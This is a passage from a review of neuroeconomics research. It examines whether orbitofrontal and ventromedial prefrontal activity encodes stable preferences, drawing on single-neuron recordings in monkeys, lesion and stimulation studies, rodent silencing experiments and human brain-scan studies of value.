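Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reconcile the two results through range adaptation, in which a neuron adjusts its sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose a monkey values raisins at 10, apple at 6 and cereal at 2, and a cell fires at its lowest rate for the lowest value in a block and at its highest rate for the highest value. The cell then fires at its lowest rate for apple when the other food is raisins and at its highest rate when the other food is cereal, although apple is worth 6 in both cases. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of foods for a whole block, which gave neurons time to adapt. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad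 mixed their pairs, so the range hardly changed from one trial to the next. Neurons adapt partly from trial to trial, but full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

This explanation fits the 1999 data, but so does the simpler explanation that the cells registered only which food was better. Each block had only two foods, so there was no middle value, and a cell that ranked the foods would behave just like one that rescaled their values. The juice experiments help distinguish the two explanations because they include intermediate amounts. Offer value cells fire at intermediate rates for those amounts, which they would not do if they only ranked the two juices.

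### Adjusting to the range on offer

Range adaptation is strong in the OFC. Padoa-Schioppa compared 937 offer value responses from sessions with value ranges of 2 to 10 units, and found that the span of firing rates did not differ significantly between ranges.

Adapting to the range of values on offer lets a cell distinguish them more finely. If a cell can raise its firing rate by 20 impulses a second and has to cover all values from 0 to 100, one unit of value changes its rate by only 0.2 impulses a second, which random variation would easily hide. If offers run only from 0 to 10 and the cell adapts, one unit changes its rate by 2 impulses a second. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) proves that for cells with linear responses, this kind of adaptation gives the animal the most value on average, as long as something corrects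 the bias it would otherwise cause.

To see the bias, let Q_A and Q_B be the largest amounts of each juice on offer in a session, and let F be the most that a cell can raise its firing. After full adaptation, the cells for the two juices raise their firing by

F × q_A/Q_A and F × q_B/Q_B.

If the monkey simply chose the juice whose cells fired more, it would be indifferent when both groups of cells fired equally, which is when q_B/q_A = Q_B/Q_A. If the experimenter offered up to 2 drops of A and up to 5 of B, one drop of A would be worth 2.5 drops of B. Raising the limit for B to 10 drops would make one drop of A worth 5 drops of B. The exchange rate would depend entirely on the experimenter's ranges and not on the monkey's taste.

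Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions. In each session they halved or doubled the range of one juice between two blocks of trials and measured the exchange rate in both. Uncorrected adaptation would have made one rate about twice the other. The ratio of the two rates averaged 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1. The monkeys' preferences thus stayed the same while the cells that supply the values changed their sensitivity.

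Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections from these cells to the next stage of the decision change strength in proportion to the range of values. Suppose the true exchange rate is 3, and the brain multiplies the firing of the A cells by 3Q_A and the firing of the B cells by Q_B. The ranges then cancel, so the monkey is indifferent when there is three times as much B as A, whatever Q_A and Q_B are.

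On this account, someone who recorded only offer value cells could see the value of each juice rise and fall, but could not tell which juice the monkey liked better. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the cells' range of activity was no wider for the preferred juice than for the other. To identify the preference, an observer would also need to know the strength of the connections, which electrodes beside the cells don't measure. Chosen value cells avoid this problem within a session because the same cell responds to both juices on the same scale. An observer can find the amounts of grape and apple juice that produce equal firing and calculate the exchange rate from them.

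Neurons can also switch to representing a different juice when the menu changes. WashU Medicine describes an experiment by Xie and Padoa-Schioppa in which neurons that had represented the value of grape juice later represented the value of kiwi punch. Xie concluded that there is "no such thing as a grape juice cell". The circuit kept its organisation, because cells that supported the same option as each other before the change also did so afterwards. But researchers would have to work out again what each cell represented whenever the menu changed.

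### One value or several attributes

A common currency has to combine the chance of getting juice with the amount, and Grabenhorst and colleagues tested whether neurons in the amygdala do this. They relied on the continuity condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so they looked for gambles that each monkey liked exactly as much as a sure amount of juice.

In the choice task, a monkey could take a sure amount of juice or gamble on a larger amount, with 0.05 ml if it lost. Suppose the sure amount is 0.4 ml and the prize is 0.6 ml. A monkey that cared only about the average amount of juice would be indifferent between the two options when the probability of winning was about 64%. A monkey that enjoys risk might be indifferent at 50%, where the gamble yields only 0.325 ml on average. For that monkey, a neuron that encodes average juice should respond less to the 50% gamble than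 to the sure 0.4 ml, whereas a neuron that encodes the monkey's own valuation should respond equally to both.

In the task without choices, amygdala neurons responded equally to cues that the monkey valued equally, which suggests that they track the monkey's own valuation. One picture showed the probability, and half a second after it disappeared, another showed the amount, so the monkey had to combine them mentally. The choice tests usually took place on different days from the recordings, so the match between neural responses and choices held across days and across two ways of measuring, which is more than most of the juice experiments show. During choices, neurons in the same area also signalled the value of the chosen option and the choice itself.

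The experiment supports one of the theorem's four conditions. It does not test another, independence, and Grabenhorst and colleagues note that both people and animals violate it. A brain can thus put probability and amount on one scale without combining them as expected utility requires.

*Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, from Wolfram Schultz's group, reports similar integration in the OFC of monkeys choosing between bundles with different amounts of two juices. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles that the monkeys chose equally often, even though the amounts differed. The neurons responded more strongly to a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one of the juices.

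Perkins and Rich (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same area in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. Each option was a pair of coloured bars, one showing how sweet the drink was and the other showing the probability of getting it. A bar's colour determined whether taller meant better or worse, which let Perkins and Rich find out which bars the monkeys were comparing. A monkey that first combines the two bars of an option should struggle when those two follow opposite rules. If it instead compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, it should struggle when the matching bars of the two options follow opposite rules.

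The monkeys struggled in the second case. When the matching bars followed opposite rules, they chose the better option less reliably, even if it was both sweeter and more likely. Opposite rules within an option made no difference. A model that added sweetness and probability also fitted the choices better than one that multiplied them. Expected utility multiplies them because extra sweetness should matter more when the drink is likely to arrive, whereas adding them gives extra sweetness the same weight however likely the drink is.

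Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 OFC neurons. At any moment, about 10% encoded both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen option in the way an integrated value requires, while 20–30% encoded only one attribute. Almost none encoded the combined value of the rejected option, which a comparison of whole values would require. Eye tracking showed that neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was looking at, and that the value of the same attribute in the other option had the opposite effect on their firing. When the monkey looked at the sweetness of the first drink, for example, the activity reflected how that sweetness compared with the second drink's.

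The display probably explains part of the disagreement. Separate bars for sweetness and probability make it easy to compare one attribute at a time. In the juice task, a single group of squares shows both the flavour and the amount, so it would be odd to compare the flavours first and the amounts afterwards. If the display has this effect, the OFC may compute whole values in the juice task and compare attributes in the task with bars, and a reading of "the value" of an option would make sense only in the juice task. The result also weakens the case for a general value scale, because choices outside the laboratory often resemble the task with bars. For example, someone comparing two flats sees the rents and sizes as separate numbers.

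### Value, or something that goes with it

Hayden and Niv argue that a neuron's firing can correlate with value without representing it. Monkeys pay more attention to a better offer, prepare to act on it and act more vigorously to get it, so the firing of a neuron involved in any of these would also correlate with value. The results of Perkins and Rich make attention a particular concern. If firing depends on where the monkey looks, and monkeys look more at the options they like, average firing over many trials could resemble a value signal even if no neuron encoded the value of a whole option.

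Hayden and Niv also object that many of the signals are relative. A cell that responds to apple only when the alternative is cereal does not encode value as they define it. Range adaptation partly answers this objection. An adapted cell still carries information about amounts of value, and the monkeys' steady exchange rates suggest that later stages of the decision can recover it. But if cells adapt, no firing rate stands for a fixed amount of value, which is the kind of value Hayden and Niv deny that neurons represent by default.

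Many OFC neurons also respond to more than one variable. Padoa-Schioppa's group has generally sorted cells into distinct types, while other researchers find that most neurons mix several variables. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from mice without assigning each neuron to a single type, and found that about half encoded two or more variables. The wider organisation of the circuit looked much the same whether or not they assigned neurons to single types.

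Researchers can decode value, meaning estimate it from the activity of many neurons together, even when individual neurons respond to both value and choice. Suppose one neuron's firing rate follows value plus choice and another's follows value minus choice, where choice is 1 for accepting an offer and 0 for refusing it. Adding the two rates gives twice the value, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the choice. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, did something similar with many neurons while monkeys weighed benefits against drawbacks. They found weighted combinations of activity that represented value separately from choice. However, a decoder picks up anything that varies with the experimenter's measure of value, so if attention varies with that measure too, the decoder may be detecting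 attention.

The way neurons encode value also differs between species. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found groups of neurons in mice that matched the three kinds in monkeys, except that the mouse neurons assigned values to locations, whereas the monkey neurons assigned them to juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that in rodents, different neurons encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives. Monkeys are the better guide to people, but the mouse results show that an animal can make sensible trade-offs between juices with a differently organised code.

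Hayden and Niv's additivity test, in which a monkey sees two familiar 0.1 ml offers together for the first time, would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a neuron fires 5 more impulses a second for one such offer and 10 more for a single offer of 0.2 ml. For the pair, it should fire 10 more if it encodes the value of the whole option, but only 5 more if it encodes the cue the monkey is looking at. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had run the test by 2021. None of the recordings described here is equivalent to it. Schultz's experiments with bundles come closest, because they show neurons combining two rewards. However, his group had to offer bundles repeatedly to find out which ones the monkeys liked equally, so the monkeys could have learned about the combinations directly.

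Recordings alone also cannot show whether the activity contributes to the choice. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupts the comparison of values.

### How stable the neural values are

These recordings best support a claim of stability only within a session. During a session, a monkey's exchange rate stays the same when the alternative or the range of amounts changes, and the activity of chosen value cells is consistent with that rate. Padoa-Schioppa said in 2007, according to the Harvard Gazette, that the neurons could help to explain why decisions are consistent "over the short term". Researchers measure a new exchange rate in each session and use that day's rate to calculate the values they look for in the neurons. A good match therefore shows that the neurons' activity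 fits the preference measured that day, but not that the preference is the same as it was a month earlier.

The responses of OFC neurons change when an animal's preferences change. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* recounts early findings that these neurons respond less to an odour once an animal has drunk its fill of the juice associated with it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, studied this with bundles of two juices. As monkeys drank, they tired of one juice faster than the other, and both their choices and the responses of their OFC neurons shifted accordingly. The juices themselves stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the neurons encode subjective value, and it counts against the idea that they hold a fixed ordering beneath the animal's changing choices. Even a perfect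 scan would therefore show that a person has different preferences when thirsty than after lunch.

The conditions of the experiments also favour consistency. Grabenhorst and colleagues trained one monkey for about 24 months and the other for about 18 before recording, and the animals got most of their liquid in the laboratory. Perkins and Rich's monkeys completed more than 1,000 trials in an average session. Animals that make the same few choices thousands of times, and taste the result within seconds, have ample opportunity to settle on an exchange rate, while people choosing a flat or a pension have no such practice. Monkeys also make no verbal reports, so these experiments cannot show whether neural values are more accurate than what someone says.

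Recordings from single neurons can show whether neural values are steadier than choices, and in one case they were. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, two monkeys made the same choices between juices in each of 241 sessions, with the offers shown sometimes together and sometimes one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and tended to favor the second offer. They also favored the juice they already preferred more strongly, which raised the measured exchange rate between the juices. At least some of these choices therefore fail the test for a stable preference.

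Recordings from 183 offer value cells, 160 chosen juice cells and 174 chosen value cells show that these effects arose at different stages. Offer value signals were weaker when the offers came in sequence, which accounts for the lower consistency. Neither bias appeared in the values themselves. The bias toward the second offer arose while the brain compared the values, and the bias toward the preferred juice arose later, shortly before the movement. Choices alone could not have shown this, because an observer could have supposed that the monkey valued a juice more when it came second.

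This is the best evidence from single neurons that brain activity can correct a misleading choice. But the correction still depends on choices, because the researchers identified the offer value cells by how well their activity matched values calculated from the monkeys' choices. They would have had no such values for a good that an animal had never chosen.

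## Damage to and stimulation of the brain's valuation areas

The recordings from monkeys leave open whether value signals affect choices or only track value. Even if a signal tracks value almost perfectly, disrupting it might not change what the monkey chooses.

The vmPFC seems to track pleasure without producing it, and the same could be true of preference. In healthy people, vmPFC activity rises with how pleasant they find food, music or winning money. But when Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, reviewed studies of people with damage to the area, they found little evidence that the damage makes experiences less pleasant. Patients in a gambling task, for example, gave normal ratings of how pleasant it was to win.

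### Inconsistent choices after damage

Damage to the vmPFC and its surroundings can make everyday choices very hard. Messimeris and colleagues describe a patient known as EVR, who could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared the restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. His basic intellectual abilities seemed intact.

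In 2007, Fellows and Farah gave people much simpler choices between pairs of famous people, colours or foods, and the answers had no consequences. People with ventromedial damage violated transitivity more often, but people with frontal damage elsewhere did not. In 2011, Camille and colleagues offered real foods and found that patients' choices were not consistent with maximising any subjective value. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012) describes both experiments as preliminary evidence that the area affects value-based choice.

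Counting cycles can't distinguish people who have lost their preferences from people who express them less reliably, because people with an intact ordering of the options also produce cycles if they make mistakes. Suppose someone always ranks crisps above biscuits and biscuits above an apple, but picks the lower-ranked snack one time in ten. If she chooses once from each of the three pairs, her choices form a cycle 9% of the time. If she picks the lower-ranked snack one time in five, the figure rises to 16%, although her ranking hasn't changed. If the damage had left these patients with no ordering, the vmPFC would be a good candidate for the place where the brain holds preferences, but we can't tell from their cycles alone whether it did.

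### A test that allows for noise

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to separate the two. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with frontal damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Each person chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles at a time. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and each person saw every pair 15 times, usually over two days. They made the choices hard by using artworks and chocolates that were close in popularity and gambles that all had the same average payoff.

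Yu and colleagues then tested for probabilistic transitivity. The idea is that a person follows some transitive ordering on every choice, but that the ordering may differ from one choice to the next. If so, then for any three items

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when offered A and B. This condition is called the triangle inequality, and it must hold whichever item we label A, B or C.

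Suppose a shopper picks crisps over biscuits 70% of the time, biscuits over an apple 70% of the time, and crisps over the apple 60% of the time. The sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1, so she passes, and she also passes if we relabel the snacks. Now suppose the figures are 80%, 80% and 40%. The sum is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, so she fails. If her choices came from a mixture of transitive orderings, she would rank biscuits above crisps 20% of the time and the apple above biscuits 20% of the time. She would therefore rank crisps first, biscuits second and the apple last at least 60% of the time, and would pick crisps over the apple at least that often. She does so only 40% of the time, so no such mixture could produce her choices.

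The 13 people with ventromedial damage each took three of these tests, one per category, and none of the 39 results violated the condition by more than chance could explain. Such violations occurred in one of 30 tests among people with other frontal damage and in five of 60 among healthy people. Five of these six violations involved gambles.

The test is demanding in that only about 5% of all possible sets of ten choice percentages satisfy it. But someone who flips a coin for every choice also passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Passing therefore shows that a person's choices don't require an intransitive rule, but not that the person has a stable preference. One patient's choices between artworks were never more lopsided than 73% to 27% for any pair, and for some pairs they were 53% to 47%, so it would be hard to say with confidence which artwork that patient liked best.

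Yu and colleagues fitted a model to people's choices and response times to measure the noise directly. In the model, evidence builds up towards the option that the person usually prefers, with random noise at each step, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. The noise averaged 0.12 in the ventromedial group, 0.09 in the healthy group and 0.07 in the group with other frontal damage. No other part of the model differed between groups. The ventromedial group also took less time than healthy people to pick the option they usually ranked lower (an average of 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.4), which is consistent with greater noise. However, the noise, the strength of the evidence and the threshold cannot all be estimated at once, so Yu and colleagues gave everyone the same threshold. Weaker evidence combined with a lower threshold would fit the ventromedial group's choices equally well,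 so these patients may have been less careful as well as less certain.

Yu and colleagues also tested a separate set of choices in which each pair appeared only once. They counted a choice as cyclical if the person picked the item that they had chosen less often overall. About 10% of choices were cyclical in the ventromedial group and 6% in the healthy group, much as in earlier studies. But the figure was 9% in the group with other frontal damage, whereas the earlier studies had found an increase only after ventromedial damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may explain this increase, because other frontal areas help with decisions about risk. Their data give this little support, since the differences between groups did not vary detectably from one category to another. The case for a special role of the vmPFC therefore rests mainly on the repeated choices, which were no noisier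 in people with other frontal damage than in healthy people.

Yu and colleagues conclude that several brain areas help value options, so the others can partly make up for the loss of the vmPFC. They think these areas likely include the striatum and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Damage to the hippocampus also makes choices less consistent. But they also suggest that the vmPFC may help people repeat earlier choices rather than compute values. Someone who remembers choosing one painting over another may simply choose it again. In that case, healthy people's choices would be consistent partly because they remember their answers, and that consistency would be weaker evidence of a lasting preference than it seems.

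### When damage removes a bias

Some choices improve after damage. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people chose repeatedly between a red and a blue square. Each colour won either 70% or 30% of the time, and switched between these rates independently of the other. After choosing, people bet between £1 and £20 that they would win. On average, a £20 bet gains £8 if the chosen colour is winning 70% of the time and loses £8 if it is winning 30%. The size of the bet should therefore depend only on how likely the chosen colour is to win.

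The 33 healthy volunteers bet more when the colour they chose had a higher value, but two irrelevant factors also affected their bets. They tended to bet about as much as on the previous round, and they bet less when the other colour was also good. Both biases were weaker in 16 patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side of the brain, but these patients won less money, about £8 on average compared with £14 for the volunteers.

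A man known as MJ, who had damage to the vmPFC on both sides, won £114, more than anyone else in the experiment. He picked winning colours about as often as other people, but matched his bets more closely to the value of the colour he had chosen and was less influenced by his previous bet. Outside the laboratory he had trouble making decisions, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. He is also a single case, whose damage came from an assault 29 years earlier. The assault may have caused further injury that doesn't show up on scans, and he had had a long time to adapt.

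*Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting* (2025) found a related effect in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. Electrical stimulation there also weakened the influence of the previous bet and made bets follow the value of the choice more closely. The bias toward repeating a bet may therefore depend on a network that includes both areas.

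These findings complicate the use of brain activity to correct people's choices. In recordings from monkeys choosing between juices offered in sequence, the biases arose after OFC cells had registered the juices' values, so the cells' activity was a better guide to those values than the choices were. But if the human vmPFC helps to produce some biases, as Manohar and colleagues suggest, its activity could be biased in the same way as the choices it was supposed to correct.

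### Changing choices with electric current

The best evidence that value signals affect choices comes from stimulating the OFC of monkeys. A referee remarks in the *Peer Review File* (2020) for the first of these experiments that, ideally, an experimenter would stimulate only the cells for one juice and see whether the monkey chose that juice more often. But in monkeys the cells for different juices lie side by side, so a current excites both kinds.

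Padoa-Schioppa's group got around this by using range adaptation, which makes the same increase in firing represent more value when the range of values on offer is wider. Suppose one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B, and the monkey sees offers of up to 2 drops of A and up to 12 drops of B. In drops of B, the value of A ranges up to 6 and the value of B up to 12. If the current raises the firing of both groups of neurons by a tenth of its full range, it adds 0.6 to the value of A and 1.2 to the value of B. Before stimulation, one drop of A and three drops of B were each worth 3. During stimulation they are worth 3.6 and 4.2, so the monkey should choose B.

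The monkeys did shift towards the juice with the wider range. Padoa-Schioppa's group reports in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that this shift was largest at 50 microamperes. It disappeared at 100 or more, where current disrupts normal firing. In another experiment, the monkeys saw one offer and then the other. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) reports that a strong current during one offer made them more likely to choose the other.

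When the group stimulated two monkeys with much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamperes, during the second of two offers, the monkeys chose less consistently, but the exchange rate between the juices stayed the same. Stimulation during the first offer did not make choices less consistent. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, the current probably disrupted the comparison without changing the values. The monkeys responded as quickly as before and completed as many trials, so they hadn't lost interest in the task.

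These experiments show that OFC activity influences choices rather than merely reflecting them. Changing it changed the monkeys' choices, and one of the changes was in a direction that the researchers could predict from the way the cells encode value. The experiments don't show that the OFC stores a monkey's preference for apple juice, because a brain area can influence choices without storing the preferences behind them.

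Switching off part of the OFC is a better test of whether monkeys need it. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, trained two monkeys to weigh 1, 2 or 4 drops of liquid against 1, 2 or 4 rounds of work. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, at places in the OFC where they had recorded value signals. The monkeys chose the worse option more often than after an injection of salt water, but only when the two options were close in value. They still preferred a large reward for little work to a small reward for a lot of work. The drug silenced only part of the OFC, so other parts may have carried out the easier comparisons. Even so, the result resembles what Yu and colleagues found in people, because the monkeys kept a broadly sensible ordering but chose less reliably between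 options of similar value.

### Disagreement between mice and rats

In mice, silencing the OFC has a stronger effect. Kuwabara and colleagues let mice choose between water and sugar water, with odours signalling the amounts. They silenced the lateral orbital area, the part of a mouse's brain that best corresponds to the central OFC in monkeys, by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. In all seven mice, choices became noisier and the exchange rate between the drinks varied more from session to session. Most of the mice relied more on simple habits, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no such effect in three mice whose neurons did not respond to it.

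The shifting exchange rates might mean that the mice had lost their usual preference for sugar water, though part of the variation could also come from the noise. When an animal's choices depend only weakly on the amounts offered, a slight bias can greatly change the point at which it seems indifferent.

In a similar experiment, reported in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. They used light to silence the medial OFC on half the trials in each session. With or without the light, the rats valued one pellet of their preferred flavour at about 1.65 of the other on average, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. Silencing the area also did not make their choices noisier.

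Gardner and colleagues also tested transitivity across days, by checking whether the exchange rate between the first and third of three flavours equalled the first-to-second rate multiplied by the second-to-third rate. The match was just as close when the light was on. An earlier experiment by the same group had found no effect on choice from silencing the lateral OFC, which corresponds more closely to the area Kuwabara and colleagues silenced in mice.

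A failure to silence the neurons could explain these results, so Gardner and colleagues checked for it. In slices of brain tissue from three of the rats, the light reduced the neurons' firing. The other rats took a test in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last, and they gave up sooner when the light was on. In the earlier experiment on the lateral OFC, silencing had changed how rats responded to a cue for food that had lost its value, even though it did not change their choices between pellets.

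Kuwabara and colleagues doubt that the earlier rat experiment silenced the lateral OFC well enough. The virus that makes neurons sensitive to light works more reliably in mice, and their method usually silences an area more completely. The rats also made their economic choices before the control test, when the virus had had less time to work. This concern about timing is weaker for the medial OFC experiment. Gardner and colleagues began that experiment seven or eight weeks after injecting the virus and continued for about eight more weeks, and the light had no effect at any stage.

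Gardner and colleagues suggest instead that well-trained animals can choose between familiar foods in several ways. A rat might remember how good each pellet tastes, or have learned which symbol to touch, and different circuits can support each method. On this view, the OFC matters most when an animal has to work out the value of something new or changed. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the monkeys in the stimulation experiments were well trained too. But stimulating an area and silencing it test different things. A current can make the OFC send misleading signals to the rest of the brain, distorting a decision the brain could have made without the OFC. The results in rats and monkeys are compatible if the OFC normally takes part in choices that other areas could make on their own.

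That doesn't explain the difference between mice and rats, since both experiments involved silencing. The most likely reason is that one method silenced the OFC more completely than the other, though the tasks also differed. The mice had to judge amounts from the strength of two odours, while the rats saw clear symbols on a screen. Choices based on odours may depend more on the OFC. The light may also have affected how the mice smelled the offers, which Kuwabara and colleagues consider unlikely but can't rule out. Settling the matter would require testing both species on the same task with the same method.

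### Stimulating the human brain

Some direct evidence in people comes from patients with electrodes in their brains. In *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded from the OFC of 15 patients while they made risky decisions. Differences in patients' willingness to take risks correlated with how closely slow rhythms of activity matched across the OFC. Electrical stimulation of the OFC made patients take fewer risks and respond faster, without impairing their decisions overall.

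This is a change in what people chose, not just how reliably they chose it. But stimulating areas other than the OFC can have such an effect too. *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* found that people also bet more cautiously when researchers stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain best known for its role in movement.

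People's risk-taking can shift without a change in what they value. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* describes an experiment in 35 people that used magnetic pulses to target a parietal area that represents numbers. It concludes that choices between gambles depend on how this area represents the sizes of the payoffs. Someone may turn down a gamble because the larger prize doesn't register as much larger, rather than because they dislike risk. The evidence from stimulating the human OFC is also limited. Pantis, Lyu and colleagues write in *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* that earlier findings were mixed and several have not been replicated.

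### Do these areas hold preferences or steady them?

People with damage to the vmPFC or the OFC can still choose by value, so these are probably not the only areas where the brain holds preferences. Messimeris and colleagues note that these patients still make decisions readily and that the effects on consistency are small. People with vmPFC damage adjust their effort to the size of a reward somewhat less than usual, whereas people with damage deeper in the brain, to the ventral striatum and the neighbouring pallidum, may stop adjusting it altogether. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* therefore suggests that these deeper structures may calculate the value of expected rewards, while the vmPFC adjusts that value to the context.

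There is better evidence that these areas steady people's choices, but that can't be all they do, because damage sometimes changes preferences in a consistent direction. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 people with vmPFC damage chose between resting and working for a reward. They were less willing to work when the reward went to somebody else than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere were. Damage that only made choices less predictable would not make people consistently less generous.

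The vmPFC helps to update values as well as to steady them. Messimeris and colleagues describe patients who kept choosing pictures associated with a food even after they had eaten their fill of it. A healthy vmPFC thus seems to make people's choices more consistent while nothing relevant changes, but also to help them adjust when something does.

Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, conclude from studies of brain damage and brain scans that the vmPFC and nearby frontal areas may matter most when people have to work out an option's value from several features. However, the effect of damage depends on the task. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients weighed the features of artworks differently from other people, but weighed those of houses in the usual way.

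On balance, the vmPFC and the OFC help to work out, update and stabilise preferences, but no experiment has shown that either area alone holds them. Researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and part of the thalamus, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that interfering with any of these can change choices. If a scan showed a stronger vmPFC response to crisps than to fruit but the shopper bought fruit, the scan might have detected a preference that she failed to act on, or it might equally have missed what the other areas contributed to her choice.

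## Predicting people's choices from brain scans

A brain scan could be a good guide to what people choose even if it misses part of a preference. The signals for different goods would have to lie on a single scale and predict choices that the researcher hadn't already used to interpret them.

### One scale for different goods

In 2007, Plassmann and colleagues scanned people while they bid for snacks in an auction that rewards honest bids. The bidder states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. She buys the snack at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and otherwise buys nothing. If a snack is worth £2 to her, a bid of £1 would make her miss a bargain at £1.50, and a bid of £3 could make her pay 50p too much at £2.50. Bidding £2 avoids both mistakes. According to the review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, activity in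 the vmPFC reflected what people were willing to pay.

Later studies extended this to other goods. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues found that the same region of the vmPFC tracked the value people placed on money, trinkets and snacks. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and part of the parietal cortex followed people's preference rankings across four categories of goods. The result held when the researchers left out any one category.

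Bartra and colleagues (2013) combined many such studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, they found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with value for both money and basic rewards such as food. In the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some results and fell in others. An area that responds strongly to both very good and very bad options may track how much is at stake, which wouldn't show which option someone prefers. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing very different tasks may distort the map of value areas, so they limited their own meta-analysis to studies that used the auction.

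Recordings from inside the human brain partly support the findings from scans. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains bid for snacks. Activity at many sites, including some in the OFC, rose with the snack's value. At other OFC sites, activity also depended on the value of earlier snacks. Human value signals thus seem to depend partly on context, as they do in monkeys.

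A brain area that responds to the value of both money and snacks doesn't necessarily put them on one scale, because it could have separate cells for each that lie too close together for a scan to tell apart. A stricter test, like the one with juice bundles in monkeys, is whether different options that a person likes equally produce equal signals. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues ran this test in *Single-dimensional human brain signals for two-dimensional economic choice options*, using bundles of two milkshakes, one high in fat and the other high in sugar.

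Each of 24 people first made 504 choices between bundles. The researchers used these choices to identify 15 bundles for each person, in three groups of five. The person liked the five bundles in a group equally and preferred any bundle in a higher group to any in a lower one. Suppose someone likes 5 ml of the sugary milkshake exactly as much as a bundle with 2 ml of each milkshake. A brain area that tracks sugar or total volume should respond more to the 5 ml, while an area that tracks value should respond equally to both bundles.

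In the scanner, people saw one bundle at a time and made no choices. Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the medial OFC rose from the lowest group of bundles to the highest, but did not change significantly within a group. This is better evidence for a common scale than an overlap between areas. However, with only 24 people, the study could have missed small differences within a group, and the researchers had searched specifically for areas with this pattern. They also couldn't separate value from surprise at how good a bundle was, because the two were almost perfectly correlated in their design. But even a surprise signal would require the brain to combine the two milkshakes into one quantity. A bigger limitation is that two milkshakes are much more alike than a snack and a flat.

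### Which reward, as well as how good

The human OFC also carries information about which reward a person expects. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026), 30 hungry people learned that certain symbols predicted one of two food smells, such as orange or popcorn. Each person found the two smells about equally pleasant. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity for each expected smell. On another day, participants saw two of the symbols and then chose between planets in a computer game that each offered one of the smells.

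When both symbols predicted the same smell, the pattern in the lateral OFC resembled the earlier pattern for that smell, and differences in pleasantness could not explain this. When the symbols predicted different smells, the pattern tended to resemble the one for the smell that the person then chose. This second result depended somewhat on how the researchers drew the borders of the area. When they used a stricter method to draw them, the result fell just short of statistical significance in one analysis and just reached it in another.

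A computer that predicts choices from patterns of brain activity could be detecting what the person is thinking of, such as popcorn, rather than how much they want it. This problem affected the best-known attempt to predict choices from scans.

### Predicting choices before people make them

If researchers need a person's choices to interpret a scan, the scan adds little to the choices themselves. Smith and colleagues therefore tried to predict real choices from scans of people who did not know they would be choosing. They had some reason to expect success, because Lebreton and colleagues had found in 2009 that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum followed how much people liked paintings, faces and houses, even when they were asked to judge the items' age.

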